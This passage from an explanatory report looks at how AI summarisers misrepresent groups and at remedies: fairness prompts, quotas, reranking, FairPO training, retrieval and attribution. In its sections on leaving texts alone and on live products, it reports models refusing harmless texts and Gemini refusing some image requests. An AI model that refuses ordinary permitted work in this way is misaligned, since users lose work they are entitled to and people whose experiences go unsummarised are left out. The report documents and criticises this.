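The tweet results are less informative about the method. With the ordinary prompt, almost exactly two thirds of every model's summaries counted as unfair, which matches the share of sets in which one side had three times as many tweets as the other. The most likely explanation is that the measure scored every summary as about half from each side, so all the uneven sets failed and all the even ones passed. Either the models gave both sides equal space, or the measure could not distinguish between them.

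A prompt that supplied the true counts worked best, but the council would have to read and sort every comment first, which is much of the work it wanted the model to do. REFER has the model count instead. The user still has to name the opinions, though, and an official who has never thought about the caravan park won't ask how many comments came from it.

Identity is harder to count than opinion, because a model can usually tell from a comment whether the writer opposes the council, but not whether the writer is a refugee. Guessing from names or dialect would invite the stereotypes that the council wants to avoid. A rule that applies to everyone sometimes avoids this problem. For example, "Keep every speaker's stated profession" covers Amina Yusuf without anyone having to identify her as a refugee. The council would still need to check the results, since an instruction can have the opposite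 effect. When Aghaebe and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to keep the patient group in mind, it kept fewer age terms for adults.

Huijzer and Chen tested longer instructions that set out rules of equal treatment, warned that a biased answer could damage someone's life, or cast the model as an unbiased expert. The most effective version combined the rules and the expert role with step-by-step guidance. It narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average, but only in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Across all the instructions, the gap shrank more when the text stated the person's background and gender (15%) than when these could only be inferred from a name (9%).

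For summaries, they also tried asking the model to use only sentences or phrases from the original. They had found too little bias in the ordinary summaries to report whether any instruction reduced it, so this one's effect is unknown. It should stop a model from changing "told the council" to "voicing concern", but the model could still copy the sentence about Yusuf's arrival as a refugee and leave out the one about her profession.

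### Choosing the content

A developer can check a model's output and reject it if it fails, rather than rely on the model to follow an instruction. *Fair Summarization* (Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal, 2024) did this for extractive summaries of tweets labelled by dialect as White-aligned, Hispanic or African-American. Each summary had to contain six tweets from a set of 60, half of them from one group and half from another.

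FairGPT prompts GPT-3.5 to pick three tweets from each group. Because the model sometimes copies only part of a tweet, a program matches its output to the original tweets, then counts how many come from each group. If the counts are wrong, the model generates a new summary. This took 1.6 repetitions on average and never more than ten. Another method, FairExtract, pairs tweets of similar meaning from the two groups, sorts the pairs into three clusters and takes the most central pair from each, all without a chatbot.

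The researchers compared these methods with others on five automatic quality measures. Higher scores are better in every column, and a balance of 1 means three tweets from each group.

| Method | SUPERT | BLANC | SummaQA | BARTScore | UniEval | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without a quota | 0.668 | 0.140 | 0.065 | −0.642 | 0.434 | 0.698 |
| FairGPT | 0.644 | 0.139 | 0.075 | −0.821 | 0.418 | 1 |
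| FairExtract | 0.530 | 0.140 | 0.066 | −1.801 | 0.411 | 1 |
| Random, three from each group | 0.526 | 0.137 | 0.065 | −1.776 | 0.386 | 1 |

With the quota, GPT-3.5's summaries scored slightly lower on four quality measures and somewhat higher on the fifth. FairExtract did hardly better than picking three tweets from each group at random. No people rated the summaries, so it isn't clear whether readers would notice the differences.

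GPT-3.5's balance score of 0.698 is about what drawing six of the 60 tweets at random would give on average (0.70), so the score by itself is not evidence of bias. A quota still helps, because a single summary with five tweets from one group misleads its readers even if the next summary leans the other way.

A quota ensures that a group is included in a summary, but not that the summary conveys the group's point of view. In an example about Chicago, FairGPT removed a joke about the "Kitchen Clown Bandits" from the White-aligned group and added a tweet from the African-American group about looking for something to do. The new summary reflects how both groups write, which an abstractive summary might have lost, but readers learn little from it about what either group thinks of the city.

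Rejecting bad drafts can also work for abstractive summaries. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B articles from the political left and right on the same topic and had it summarise one side's view. The model wrote nine drafts. Another model scored each for faithfulness and coverage of that side's main points, and the system kept the best. This worked better than having several copies of the model debate the summary or having one model criticise and revise its own draft, both of which brought only marginal gains. The small model could evidently write good summaries, but not reliably. The system has to generate and score nine drafts for every summary that a reader sees.

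The approach depends on how accurate the scorer is. Ri and colleagues tested possible scorers on 370 summaries they had built with known faults. One summary, about Florida governor Ron DeSantis, turned criticism of his proposed election police into praise. A language model's scores for coverage had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values, compared with 0.47 for word overlap. But the faults were omissions and reversals of whole arguments, and a scorer that catches those might still miss a change from "the designer" to "some residents".

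### Training for fairness

Ri and colleagues then trained the model on the ranked drafts to favor the kind of summary that had scored well. This improved the summaries further, especially their faithfulness, and the trained model doesn't have to write nine drafts each time.

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, trained models to balance groups in their summaries. Their method, FairPO, creates its own examples of better and worse summaries. Suppose a model's summary of the comments on the barrier gives too much weight to the town and too little to the farmers. FairPO has the model write two more summaries, one with a tenth of the comments removed at random from the town's and one with a tenth removed from the farmers'. It then compares all three and trains the model to prefer the most balanced summary to the least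 balanced.

Even if each summary is nearly balanced, a group can be under-represented overall when the remaining errors all go against it. FairPO therefore tracks which groups the model has recently favoured. If farmers have been getting too little coverage, for example, it gives more weight in training to good summaries that cover them more.

The researchers trained 7-to-9-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, and compared them with the same models given a prompt that asked for fairness. The table shows the range of results across the three models, relative to their ordinary summaries.

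| | Fairness prompt | FairPO |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven coverage within a summary | 6–9% lower | 12–21% lower |
| Consistent tilt across summaries | 39–52% lower | 62–73% lower |
| Quality, in net wins per 100 comparisons | 0 to 51 fewer | 2 to 16 more |

Both remedies reduced the consistent tilt much more than the unevenness of individual summaries. FairPO reduced both more than the prompt did, and it didn't appear to harm quality. The prompt did little harm to the quality of Mistral's summaries but seriously harmed Gemma 2's, which lost far more comparisons than they won on fluency, relevance and factual accuracy. A small language model judged quality, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

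Human readers judged FairPO's summaries fairer in 18 of 30 pairs, and those of a model with more conventional preference training fairer in 9. The difference was statistically significant in the researchers' own test, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

Li and colleagues argue that fairness prompts depend on users already knowing about the problem and which groups it affects. Training shifts that burden to the developer, who must decide in advance which groups matter and needs labels for the training texts, though not for the comments that a council later pastes in. FairPO's groups were opinions, such as positive and negative reviews or left and right, and the researchers trained and tested each model on one kind of text. A model that has learned to balance praise and complaints about products may therefore not represent refugees any more fairly.

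### Finding more varied sources

Better writing can't help the farmers if their pages never reach the model, but correcting the search may not be enough either. In the earlier example of an answer engine, after losses in retrieval and writing, the model used 25 of the council's pages and 16 of the farmers'. If the developer makes the system retrieve 50 pages from each group, the model will still use 25 of the council's but only 20 of the farmers', because it uses a smaller share of the farmers' pages, so the correction closes less than half of the gap.

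A model can leave out much of what its sources say when it writes. GPT-3.5, given ten articles about each news story, omitted most of the points on which the articles differed. Newer models may well do better, but giving a model a source doesn't ensure that its answer will include what the source says.

More variety can also distort the balance of opinion, as *WARP* found with customer reviews. For a question about the barrier, a search for maximum variety might give a page by one person who thinks floods are a hoax the same weight as a page representing the views of 30 farmers.

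A search can't retrieve what people never published, so if the families in the caravan park have written nothing online, the council has to ask them directly.

### Showing who disagrees

A summary can also make its own limits easier to see by saying who holds each view. "The council says that the barrier passed its inspection. Amina Yusuf, who designed it, says that it will fail within five years" reveals a conflict that "some have raised concerns" hides. Naming people takes more words and gives the model more chances to credit the wrong person, which was the most common error in the audit of AI browsers. A false attribution can do more damage than a vague one, so a developer who adds names should also check them against the source. Some people would also rather not be named, so "one resident" is better for someone who describes abuse in a public consultation.

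Another way is to work out where people disagree before the model writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* tests this on film reviews. A model first records what each critic thought of seven aspects, including the plot, the performances and the pacing. A formula then finds the set of verdicts that conflicts least with the critics' views overall, and a language model turns those verdicts into prose. This method doesn't require anyone to label the critics by group.

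GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for how clearly they showed disagreement. Llama 3.2 3B's summaries scored 1.2 when the model combined the reviews itself and 6.4 when the formula did. With GPT-5, using the formula lowered the score from 6.7 to a little over 5. The method seems most useful for small models, such as those that run on phones, and may make a stronger model perform worse.

A fixed list of aspects also limits what a summary can include. If the council's list covered the cost, safety and appearance of the barrier, the summary might leave out the families' request for a flood warning system. In its simplest form, the formula can also leave out minority views. If six of ten critics like the plot and four don't, it selects "good plot" because that verdict conflicts with the fewest critics.

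Warning readers about a model's tendencies is an easier option. Li and colleagues suggest that people who know that models tend to over-represent negative reviews can allow for this when they read a summary, and a positionality portrait could help researchers who summarise interviews make similar allowances. But readers may not be able to adjust in this way. In the experiment with the stop and yield signs, labelling the summary as AI-written made no significant difference.

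### Letting people correct a summary

The people a summary describes often know best what it gets wrong. If Mrs Smith could read a summary before it entered her care file, she could point out that "independent" gives the wrong idea of how she manages. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. That right may not be enough here, since "independent" can mislead without being strictly inaccurate, and Mrs Smith can't object to a summary she hasn't seen.

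Correction takes staff time, and it favours people who have the health, confidence and language skills to take part. If only some clients reply, their files may become fairer while the others stay the same. A social worker could reduce this problem by reading the summary aloud during a visit.

People may also want to remove things that are true. A news summary about a police shooting describes the officer as well as the person who died, and the officer may well prefer the phrase "officer-involved shooting". Letting people add a comment or correct a fact is safer than letting them rewrite the text, because the reader can then see both versions.

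### Leaving some texts alone

Sometimes it is best for a system to direct readers to a passage without summarizing it. If a woman has spoken at length in an interview about being molested as a child, the system could tell the researcher that the interview contains an account of abuse and where to find it. This respects her choice to speak about the abuse more than omitting it would, and it avoids reducing her account to half a sentence.

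But refusing to summarise can also leave people out, and models sometimes refuse harmless texts, as Apple's did. If a system declines texts about abuse, racism or war more often than others, people who lived through such experiences will appear less often in anything built from the summaries. An auditor should therefore count refusals by group as well as examine the summaries. Refusals do less harm when the system tells readers what is missing.

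### Corrections in live products

The results for prompts, quotas, reranking and training all come from benchmarks. Companies have also changed live products, generally after public complaints, but news reports rarely show how much the changes helped.

The best-known case is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of a Black George Washington and of racially diverse soldiers in the Nazi army, and refused similar requests for pictures of white people, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*. Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and that "we got it wrong".

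The likely cause was an attempt to make images of people more varied, which Gemini also applied to historical groups whose makeup is known. A mixed group is reasonable in a picture of doctors, but in a picture of Nazi soldiers it is false and obscures the regime's racism. Huijzer and Chen suggest a similar overcorrection in text, where efforts to reduce bias in training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured African Americans in their yes-or-no decisions.

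This mistake is easier to prevent in summaries, because they can be checked against a source. Remedies that preserve what the source says are safer than remedies that add variety. An instruction to keep every stated profession can't make a faithful summary false, but an instruction to mention more women could lead a model to invent one when summarizing a report on five male surgeons. However, remedies that preserve the source can't help people whom the source left out.

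Other corrections are too narrow. Google's changes of August 2026, for example, left in place some of the warnings about being alone with people of particular nationalities. Companies should block the searches that make headlines, because doing so quickly removes a real harm. But the associations that made an Algerian seem more dangerous than an Italian may remain in the model and appear in its answers to other questions.

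Before calling such a problem fixed, a company could run the same counterfactual test on wordings, groups and languages that nobody had complained about. It could also publish the results from before and after the change, so outsiders could tell whether the change corrected the general pattern or only the examples in the news.
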